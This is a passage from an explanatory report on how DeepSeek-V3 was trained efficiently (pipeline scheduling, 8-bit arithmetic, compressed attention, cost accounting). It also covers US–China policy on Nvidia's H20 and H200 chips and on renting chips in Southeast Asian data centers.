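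The engineers also sent tokens to the experts in 8 bits, which halves the outward traffic again. They kept the returning results in 16 bits because they are more sensitive to rounding. By Epoch AI's arithmetic, sending four copies at 1 byte per number would cut the 11 days to less than three.

Even so, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating, so DeepSeek designed a schedule called DualPipe to do both at once. In an ordinary pipeline, the software cuts a batch into small pieces and passes them from one stage to the next. This creates idle time, called a bubble, because the last stages wait for the first piece to arrive and the first stages wait at the end for the corrections to come back.

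DualPipe feeds in pieces from both ends of the pipeline. Each group of chips holds one stage from the early layers and one from the late layers, and usually has one piece moving forward and another moving back. The software divides the work on each piece into computing attention, sending tokens to the experts, doing the experts' arithmetic, and collecting the results. It interleaves the two pieces so that the chips calculate for one while the tokens of the other are in transit.

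The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives formulas for the bubble under DualPipe and two older schedules. In these formulas, p is the number of stages, F is the time for a forward pass, B is the time for a backward pass, W is the part of B spent computing corrections to the parameters, and F&B is the time for a forward and a backward pass that overlap. The example assumes p = 16 and W = 1. A forward pass takes 1 unit of time for arithmetic and 1 for communication, so F = 2. A backward pass takes 2 units for arithmetic and 1 for communication, so B = 3. When the two passes overlap, DualPipe hides the communication completely, leaving only the 3 units of arithmetic, so F&B = 3.

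| Schedule | Bubble | Bubble in the example | Copies of the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (p − 1)(F + B) | 75 | 1 |
| ZB1P | (p − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 45 | 1 |
| DualPipe | (p/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) | 21 | 2 |

DualPipe's disadvantage is that it requires a second copy of the parameters, though this used little extra memory because each chip held only a small share of the experts. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that feeding the pipeline from both ends later proved unnecessary. In the actual training run, the chips sat idle in the pipeline bubble for 2.1 seconds of each 19.9-second step.

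Overlapping communication with computation also leaves less of each chip for arithmetic. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 small processors, called streaming multiprocessors, to send and receive data, forward it between InfiniBand and NVLink, and add up the experts' results. While these 20 processors, 15% of the total, handle traffic, their matrix circuits sit idle. The engineers wrote part of the communication software in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, so that the 20 processors would interfere less with the other 112. Zhao and colleagues ask chipmakers to build a separate communication processor into future chips.

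### Training in 8 bits

To save time and memory, DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, but Zhao and colleagues know of no earlier large open model that used it.

The main difficulty is the format's narrow range. DeepSeek used the common version with 4 exponent bits, whose largest value is 448 and whose smallest step is about 0.002. Suppose a matrix contains one outlier of 4,480 and many values around 0.005. To fit the outlier, the software has to divide the whole matrix by 10, so the small values become 0.0005 and round to zero.

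DeepSeek scaled small groups of numbers separately, so that an outlier makes only its own group less accurate. Activations, the numbers that represent tokens as they pass through the model, get one scaling factor for every 128 values of a token, or 56 factors for a token with 7,168 values. Parameters get one factor for each block of 128 by 128.

The choice of groups affected whether training worked. Block-wise scaling would have been simpler for the activations too, because the backward pass needs the same matrices with their rows and columns swapped, and square blocks don't have to be rescaled after the swap. But when DeepSeek used blocks for the corrections passed backward through the layers, a 16-billion-parameter model diverged (its training broke down) in a run of about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek suspects that these corrections vary too much between tokens for 128 tokens to share a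 scaling factor.

Long sums also lost precision. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is the sum of thousands of products, but in 8-bit mode the H800's matrix circuits keep only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the running total to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units after every 128 products and continues the sum there in 32 bits. The scaling factors also change every 128 values, so the software can apply them in the same step. While one group of threads does this, another continues the matrix multiplication.

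Attention, the router, and the first and last steps, which turn tokens into numbers and back, stayed in 16 or 32 bits. The master copy of the parameters and the accumulated corrections to them stayed in 32 bits.

To check the recipe, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. One had about 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion and trained on 0.9 trillion. At both sizes, the loss of the 8-bit model stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit model's, a difference that DeepSeek considers normal random variation between runs. DeepSeek did not train V3 itself in 16 bits, which would have been very expensive, so nobody knows the exact difference for the full model and its 14.8 trillion tokens. But V3's training was stable, and the loss never jumped so badly that DeepSeek had to return to an earlier version of the model.

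In theory, 8-bit arithmetic can double speed, but the actual gain is smaller because only part of the work runs in 8 bits. For the same reason, memory use falls by less than half, according to Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*.

### Attention that needs less memory

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) does little for pre-training. It relieves memory when the model generates text, which matters for both inference and reinforcement learning.

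When a model writes a new token, attention compares it with all earlier tokens. Each earlier token has a key, which determines how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries its information. The software stores these keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recalculating them for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the chip has to read it again for each new token.

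V3's attention has 128 parts, called heads, which work in parallel. Storing a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every head, in 16 bits and for 61 layers, would take about 4 million bytes per token. MLA instead compresses the keys and values of all heads into one list of 512 numbers, from which the model can reconstruct them. Another 64 numbers record the token's position in the text. The cache per token is then:

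(512 + 64) × 2 bytes × 61 layers = 70,272 bytes

V3's cache of keys and values is 57 times smaller than it would be without compression. Other developers also shrink the cache, usually by letting several attention heads share the same keys and values. With that method, Llama 3.1 405B uses 516,000 bytes per token and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B uses 328,000. For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3's cache takes up 7 GB, while Llama's takes up 52 GB, most of an H800's memory.

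MLA's compression requires more arithmetic during generation. The attention heads work directly with the 512 compressed numbers instead of with keys of 128 numbers, which makes attention take about four times as much arithmetic, according to *Inference economics of language models* (2025). Epoch AI calculates that attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of V3 once a text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. The extra arithmetic is usually worthwhile because chips have spare computing capacity during generation. In training, the software can avoid most of it by reconstructing the full keys and values first.

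V3 also learned to predict the token after next, using one additional layer. During generation, this layer can predict a second token, which the full model checks in its next pass. Correct predictions mean the model has to read its parameters from memory less often per token. DeepSeek found that 85% to 90% of the predictions were right and that the model generated text 1.8 times as fast.

### How fast the chips worked

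The compute formula gives the following for V3's pre-training:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training, where a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. That is 9.6 billion seconds of chip time, so each H800 performed about 340 trillion useful operations per second. This is an MFU of 35%, measured against the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion.

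Zhao and colleagues report 385 trillion operations per second and an MFU of 39%. The difference is mostly due to attention, which the formula leaves out. The formula gives 222 billion FLOP per token, while Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion. Their results rise to 432 trillion operations per second and an MFU of 44% if they also count comparisons with later tokens, which the model never uses. These figures don't contradict one another, but V3's MFU can be compared fairly with another model's only if both were calculated the same way.

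The choice of peak makes an even bigger difference. The H800 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so the same 340 trillion are only 17% of the 8-bit peak. Since DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in 8 bits, the 16-bit peak makes the run look more efficient than it was. The 8-bit peak is somewhat too strict, because attention ran in 16 bits and could not have reached it. Epoch AI got 23% because it assumed DeepSeek had the slower version of the H800, a card that plugs into an ordinary server. Zhao and colleagues later wrote that DeepSeek used the faster module.

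Several of the overheads described above help explain the low share. The chips reserved 15% of their processors for communication and spent a tenth of each step in the bubble. They also had to convert 16-bit activations to 8-bit ones, which meant reading them from memory, writing the converted values back, and reading those again for the multiplication. Faster arithmetic does not speed up any of this, so doubling the peak lowers the share of it that a run can reach.

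Willison, a software developer, noted when V3 came out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on a similar number of tokens, or 11 times as many GPU-hours as V3. Meta used H100s, which have the same peak speed as V3's H800s. Zhao and colleagues calculated that Llama needed about 10 times as much compute per token. V3's sparse design therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference in GPU-hours, and its chips worked only a little faster than Meta's. But sparse models are harder to train efficiently, and without the work on communication and 8-bit training, V3 would probably have lost much of the savings from using fewer parameters per token.

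### What the $5.576 million covers

No number from the technical report became as famous as the cost of training. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Adapting the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

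The figure estimates what it would cost to rent 2,048 H800s for 57 days and train the model once using the final method. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* points out that DeepSeek did not rent the servers, so it did not pay this sum. The Next Platform also doubted that $2 per GPU-hour was the usual rental price in China.

The technical report states just below the calculation that the total excludes earlier research and experiments. *How DeepSeek Did It* adds salaries, data and failed runs to these omissions. SemiAnalysis's more cautious estimate puts the cost of DeepSeek's chips at over $500 million, far more than the cost of the run. SemiAnalysis also wrote that developing MLA alone took a team several months, as quoted in Overclock3D's *Researchers reveal real development costs of DeepSeek*.

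The experiments in the technical report give a lower limit for the compute DeepSeek used on research. DeepSeek tested three methods (8-bit training, the bias method and predicting a second token) on a model with 2.4 billion active parameters and on one with about 21 billion, training each model with and without the method. If these were twelve separate runs, they took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, almost a fifth of the compute used to pre-train V3. DeepSeek probably ran many more experiments that it did not publish.

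When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people ignored these limits. They mistook the $5.6 million for the cost of R1, or of everything DeepSeek had done, and compared it with the billions American companies were spending. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Others suspected deception. Windows Central's *DeepSeek's $6 million R1 cost-efficient model training might be a ruse* attributed the figure to R1 and contrasted it with SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.6 billion for servers, although the two numbers measure different things.

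The figure is credible. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported it, and thought the number of GPU-hours was, if anything, high for a model of this design. Anyone can check the number of parameters, since DeepSeek published the model, and the reported hours imply a plausible speed for each chip. The number of training tokens is harder for outsiders to verify. Epoch AI estimated that the additional training for R1 cost about $1 million more, but had to guess how many attempts the model had made at each problem.

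In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei also took the $6 million at face value but objected to comparing it with billions. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to argue for stricter controls, but he at least compared single models. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train nine to twelve months earlier and was still better than V3 at tasks such as practical programming. Amodei, too, estimated that the cost of a given capability falls by about a factor of four each year. On these numbers, V3 was several times cheaper than a somewhat better American model from the year before, roughly as the trend would predict.

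## The H20 and H200: chips sold to China with US permission

By the time DeepSeek released V3, Nvidia could no longer sell the H800 in China. Instead it sold the H20, which does arithmetic far more slowly, until the US government stopped those sales too in April 2025. The US later licensed sales of the much faster H200. Chinese developers wanted it, but by then their government was holding back imports.

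### A large chip with most of its arithmetic disabled

The H20 had a total processing performance of 2,368, so it needed more than 740 square millimeters of silicon to stay below the 2023 rule's limit of 3.2 on performance per square millimeter. A smaller chip with the same performance would have been cheaper but would have failed that test. Nvidia could reuse the H100's silicon, which measures 814 square millimeters, with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled.

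Nvidia's specifications show how lopsided the result is:

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links between chips (GB/s) | Operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 400 | 295 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 | 37 |
| H200 | 989 | 141 | 4,800 | 900 | 206 |

The last column shows arithmetic speed divided by memory bandwidth, which is the number of operations a chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte from memory.

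For pre-training, the first column matters most. V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at an MFU of 35%. At the same utilization, the two chips would need:

H800: 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (0.35 × 989 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 2.65 million hours

H20: 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (0.35 × 148 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 17.7 million hours

The H20 needs 6.7 times as many hours. With 2,048 H20s, the run would take 360 days instead of 54, and finishing it in 54 days would take about 13,700. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller, because an H20 has faster links and slower arithmetic and so would spend less of its time waiting for data. If it reached an MFU of 50%, the ratio would fall to 4.7. Finishing in 54 days would still take several times as many chips, and a cluster that large needs a larger network and breaks down more often.

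### Where the H20 is the better chip

Text generation depends more on memory bandwidth. With the earlier example's 20 billion parameters, an H20 can produce 200 tokens per second for a single user, 19% more than the H800's rate of about 168.

The H20's advantage disappears when many users share each pass. In 8-bit arithmetic, the H20 can process about 37 tokens in the time it takes to read the parameters once, and the H800 about 295. With more than about 44 users at a time, the H800 is faster. Long conversations shift the balance back toward the H20, because the chip must read each user's KV cache separately.

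How much the H20's memory bandwidth helps depends on the model's attention mechanism. Llama 3.1 405B does about 16 operations for each byte of cache it reads, which an H20 can easily handle. DeepSeek's MLA does about 240, because all 128 attention heads work on the same compressed numbers. On long texts, an H20 running V3 would therefore be limited by its arithmetic speed rather than its memory bandwidth. Brookings writes that DeepSeek optimized its models for the H20, but by this calculation MLA seems to suit the H800 much better.

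The H800 is also better suited to processing a user's prompt, because the software handles all of the prompt's tokens at once, much as in training. The H20 performs best when prompts are short and answers are long.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models often fits that description, since the model may write thousands of tokens in each attempt at a math problem. A developer with both kinds of chip can generate attempts on H20s and adjust the model's parameters on H800s, but it then has to copy the new parameters to the H20s regularly. Large batches of attempts also reduce the H20's advantage, just as large numbers of users do.

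### From bestseller to write-down

Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion from the H20 in 2024, according to Brookings. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy more H20s to run DeepSeek's models. But a million H20s would have only about as much raw computing power as 150,000 H800s.

The license requirement of April 2025 ended this business within days. Nvidia first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments, the figure Brookings gives for the write-off. It later reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

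Three months later the administration reversed itself and assured Nvidia that it would get licenses, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. President Trump defended the deal by calling the H20 "obsolete."

This time the obstacle was Beijing. On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible backdoors in the H20, meaning hidden functions that might let outsiders track a chip or shut it down. It cited proposals in the US Congress to require location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The company has since developed software that can detect which country a chip is in, but Tang and Tran report that the software appears to work only on the newer Blackwell generation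 and cannot disable a chip.

Chinese authorities told AI companies not to buy the H20, and Nvidia stopped making it. According to Brookings, Nvidia sold no H20s after the US reversal.

### Washington's terms for the H200

The H200 is a 2023 chip with the arithmetic speed of an H100 and more memory, so it is good at both pre-training and inference. Nvidia did not design it for China. In December 2025, six weeks after meeting President Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump decided to let approved Chinese customers buy it. The January 2026 rule that followed also covers AMD's comparable MI325X, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

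Tang and Tran list the conditions. An exporter must certify that its sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. Its total shipments to China may not exceed half its shipments to customers in the United States. It must also identify the final users, restrict resale, disclose who will use the chips remotely and keep out unauthorized remote users.

On the way from Taiwan to China, the chips must also pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, and the US government collects the 25% as a tariff when they enter the country. The government probably taxes the chips as imports because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

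Some researchers estimated that the rule would let Chinese companies buy almost a million H200s, which could do as much arithmetic per second as more than six million H20s. The purchases would have been by far the largest legal addition to Chinese developers' training capacity since the controls began.

BIS can check the paperwork but has little power to track chips once they are in China. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report that the Commerce Department cleared New Matrix, a Beijing firm, to assemble H200 servers. New Matrix had an empty office and ties to Wise Road, a company on a US blacklist.

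BIS may also not have reviewed the applications strictly. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed staff for months to approve H200 sales faster. Two of the publication's three anonymous sources said Kessler sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

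### Few deliveries and a large pile in Hong Kong

The licenses led to almost no sales in the first half of 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April that there had been none. In May, Reuters reported that the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Brookings writes that no H200s had been sold by the middle of that month. On July 14, Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) notes that Kessler was including Hong Kong.

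Beijing then relented a little. In July, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted companies to favor Chinese chips for inference.

By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside the mainland and allowed them to ship them to Hong Kong. Shipping them there is of limited use because Hong Kong cannot supply the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take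 deliveries*.

Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). One source said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, far less than an H200 costs. At an assumed $30,000 each, it would be 80,000 chips. Kessler's testimony rules out large sales before mid-July, so those can't explain the gap. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stored chips as sales to China, or Reuters' sources overestimated their number.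 The sales figure is more reliable, because Nvidia has to answer to investors for it.

Even the small deliveries matter for training. 10,000 H200s could repeat V3's pre-training in 11 days at the same utilization, and a company with its full allowance of 100,000 could do it in little more than one day. But 10,000 chips is not many for companies that also want to train much larger models and run many experiments.

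High prices were a sign of unmet demand. One of AsiaOne's sources said an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker but comply with the export rules. The orders had a total list price of over $35 billion, but the report does not say how many cards arrived.

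On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) presents the halt as Nvidia's choice under political pressure. That may be right, but Nvidia also had a commercial reason to stop, because its Chinese customers could not import the chips.

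### Why Beijing refused chips its developers wanted

One of several explanations Brookings offers is industrial policy. Chinese chipmakers need customers to improve their products, and every H200 takes a sale away from them. Brookings compares this to China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard, which it kept out of domestic payments for years while its own network, UnionPay, caught up. Merchants had to accept a worse service in the meantime, much as AI developers now have less compute.

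Another explanation is that China could no longer count on US permission to last. The US government allowed sales of the A800 and H800 and then barred them, and it allowed sales of the H20, stopped them and allowed them again within a few months. Chinese officials had good reason to expect the same with the H200, which would leave a developer that had planned its next models around the chip unable to buy more.

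Brookings also argues that Chinese companies no longer need American chips, since DeepSeek and others can design models for domestic ones. But after its commentary appeared in June, server prices tripled, which would be unlikely if Chinese chips were an adequate substitute. Beijing also made an exception for training, which suggests its officials thought domestic chips were good enough for much of inference but not yet for all training. Brookings' claim that American companies had "exactly zero market share" in China stopped being true with the $2.4 billion of sales that followed.

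Beijing's policy was therefore closer to rationing than to a ban. Early in 2026, Tang and Tran cited reports that Beijing sometimes approved imports only if companies also bought domestic chips, under a "70:30" ratio, and warned companies against foreign chips they did not strictly need. Tang and Tran expected H200 imports to fill the gap temporarily while domestic production grew.

The developers' interests differ from the government's. A company that trains a weaker model this year loses users to its competitors, and the benefits of a stronger Chinese chip industry come later and go partly to others. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have the further problem that Huawei, the leading domestic supplier, competes with them in cloud computing and AI.

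### The argument over selling

Huang makes two main arguments for selling. The first is about money and market position. In April 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country," as quoted by Technopolis News. The second is that refusing to sell would give Huawei a protected home market, which he repeated in early December, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Because switching away from Nvidia's CUDA software is expensive, the Trump administration hoped that H200 sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and always a step behind.

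Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the quarter in which it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, so these sales made up about 2% of the total. If the 25% tariff applied to the full price, the US government received around $600 million.

The argument about dependence is weaker, because it assumes Beijing will let companies become dependent. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than rely on better Nvidia hardware. Chinese import policy protects Huawei's market whether or not Washington issues licenses. Tang and Tran also found no sign that the H200 decision had changed China's plans to replace American technology.

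Opponents of the sales emphasize the chips' capabilities. Amodei, of Anthropic, argues that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Anthropic would benefit from such a policy, but an H200 adds almost seven times as much pre-training capacity as an H20, which supports the concern about training. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, stressed military use at a hearing on December 3 and accused Huang of putting profits above national security, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

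Beijing's rationing further weakens the case for selling. If China admits H200s mainly for training and reserves inference for domestic chips, the United States supplies compute where Chinese developers need it most and gains little of the lasting dependence it wanted in return. Supporters' best remaining argument is that the quantities have been small, but Beijing chose to keep them small and could let in the chips waiting in Hong Kong at any time.

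Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive on November 23, but H200 shipments had apparently not resumed by the hearing. The committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

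## Renting Nvidia chips in data centers outside China

Chinese developers had trouble importing the H200, but they could rent faster chips in Southeast Asia. Until November 19, 2026, US export controls depended on where the physical chip went. A Malaysian company could buy thousands of Nvidia's best processors, install them in Malaysia and lease them to a customer in China, because the chips never entered China.

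### Why renting was legal

The legal basis for these rentals dated from January 2009, when BIS advised that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under this interpretation, an operator that rents out chips is not exporting anything, provided the customer cannot download controlled software.

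Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even for its sites abroad, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Alibaba therefore could not buy H100s for its own data center in Singapore unless the exporter had a license, but a Singaporean operator could buy them without one and rent them to Alibaba.

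When the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, some older requirements became less clear. Quartz (2026) describes the resulting dispute over whether Chinese AI companies obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS said the license requirement for subsidiaries had applied since 2023. If subsidiaries bought chips without a license, they violated that requirement, unlike companies that rented chips from a non-Chinese owner.

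### How a rental works

In the usual arrangement, as the Financial Times described it in November 2025, a non-Chinese company owns and operates the data center and the Chinese developer leases it. The developer copies its training data and software to the site, runs the training job over the network and copies the finished parameters back to China. According to Morrison Foerster, the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule had created an export classification for some models' parameters, and the November 2026 rule removes that classification.

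Training text and model parameters are small enough to send over the internet. At an assumed 4 bytes per token, DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens come to about 59 terabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about five and a half days. The model's 671 billion parameters, at one byte each, take about an hour and a half.

Images and video take up far more space than text. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with 15 hard drives each, because sending their training data online would have taken too long. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. At eight chips per server, that was about 2,400 chips, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. The engineers had spent about two months preparing the data and software in China because they expected major changes to be difficult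 once they were abroad.

Chinese law bars companies from taking private data out of the country, according to the Financial Times, so developers must train in China when adapting a model to a Chinese client's data. Chips rented abroad are more useful for pre-training on public text and for serving users in other countries.

Renting is also less secure than owning, because a customer can lose access to the chips if the operator cancels the lease or the rules change. The operator has to pay for the chips before it earns any rent, and may ask the customer for a large deposit.

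### Alibaba, ByteDance and the newest chips

By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia, according to two people who spoke to the Financial Times. They said training abroad had increased steadily since April, when the United States stopped sales of the H20.

Companies rarely disclose the size of their rented clusters, but in March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through an operator called Aolani Cloud. The B200 is a Blackwell chip that performs about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the H800 or H200. If all 36,000 chips went into service, they would match the arithmetic speed of 82,000 H200s, eight times that of the 10,000 H200s ByteDance had received by August. At V3's utilization, they could repeat V3's pre-training in about 33 hours.

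Tom's Hardware reported early in 2026 that Chinese developers were also exploring cloud rentals of chips from Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Rubin chips are far too fast to be sold to China under the rule that allowed H200 sales, so renting was the only realistic legal way to use them. A large rental would also spare a developer from combining A100s, H800s and H20s in one training run. But developers can rent new chips only after an operator has bought and installed them, and operators compete with American cloud companies for those chips.

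### Megaspeed

The most disputed operator is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. Its internal records list US$13.3 billion (S$16.7 billion) in contracts for Nvidia hardware covered by US export controls on China, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

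*Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records include $3.6 billion in deposits tied to an Alibaba unit. They also include an $804 million order for GB300 systems, which use a later Blackwell chip, from a supplier linked to the Chinese server maker Inspur. If a rack of 72 chips costs about $4 million, that order would cover about 200 racks, or 14,500 chips. Contracts can fall through, so the $13.3 billion total is not a measure of how much hardware Megaspeed received.

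*Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) also found a financial connection between the two companies. Such financing is not in itself a violation, because the 2023 license requirement depends on where a buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, and a customer that pays a deposit does not become the operator's parent. A Chinese company could therefore pay for much of a data center in advance while the operator remained legally non-Chinese.

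US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing chips on to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The following month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman who used to lead it. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia.

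Megaspeed denies breaking the rules. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it repeatedly over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia says the claims that Megaspeed diverted chips were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year."

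The joint statement does not support such a firm conclusion. Inspectors can confirm that chips are in a data center on the day they visit, but not that they all stay there, and the Justice Department continued its investigation after the inspections. The statement also referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred," without saying that prosecutors had proved any.

The case became a political scandal in the fall of 2026. The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing. China's embassy called the allegation a groundless smear. Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, acknowledged an intimate relationship with her and resigned from Nvidia soon afterward. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that its secrets or national security had been compromised.

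### The rule of November 19, 2026

The US government was already reviewing legal rentals before the scandal. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and BIS was mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The review followed the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI's release of its Kimi K3 model, and that release drew attention to the practice.

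Chinese companies expected a rule. On November 12, Reuters reported that some had contacted data center operators to reserve capacity and that a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to do the same. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the story relied on three anonymous sources.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule four days later. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed.

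The rule creates two separate license requirements:

| | Data centers with Chinese customers | Shipments to five countries |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a license | Supplying advanced chips to a foreign data center that gives these customers significant compute | Supplying advanced chips to buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil |
| Exception | Commercial recommender systems | Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, subject to reporting |

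For the data center requirement, a customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, including Hong Kong, or in Macau. ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese, but an American company's office in Shanghai does not. The requirement also covers customers from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule requires data centers and exporters to check for direct and indirect ownership.

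Compute is "significant" if the chips serving these customers have a combined TPP above 12 million. About 760 H100s reach that threshold, as do about 330 B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each. The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 had a combined TPP of 32 million, almost three times the threshold. A customer who stayed just below the threshold with 750 H800s would need nearly five months to repeat V3's pre-training. The threshold is low enough to hinder large training runs but allows experiments and modest amounts of inference.

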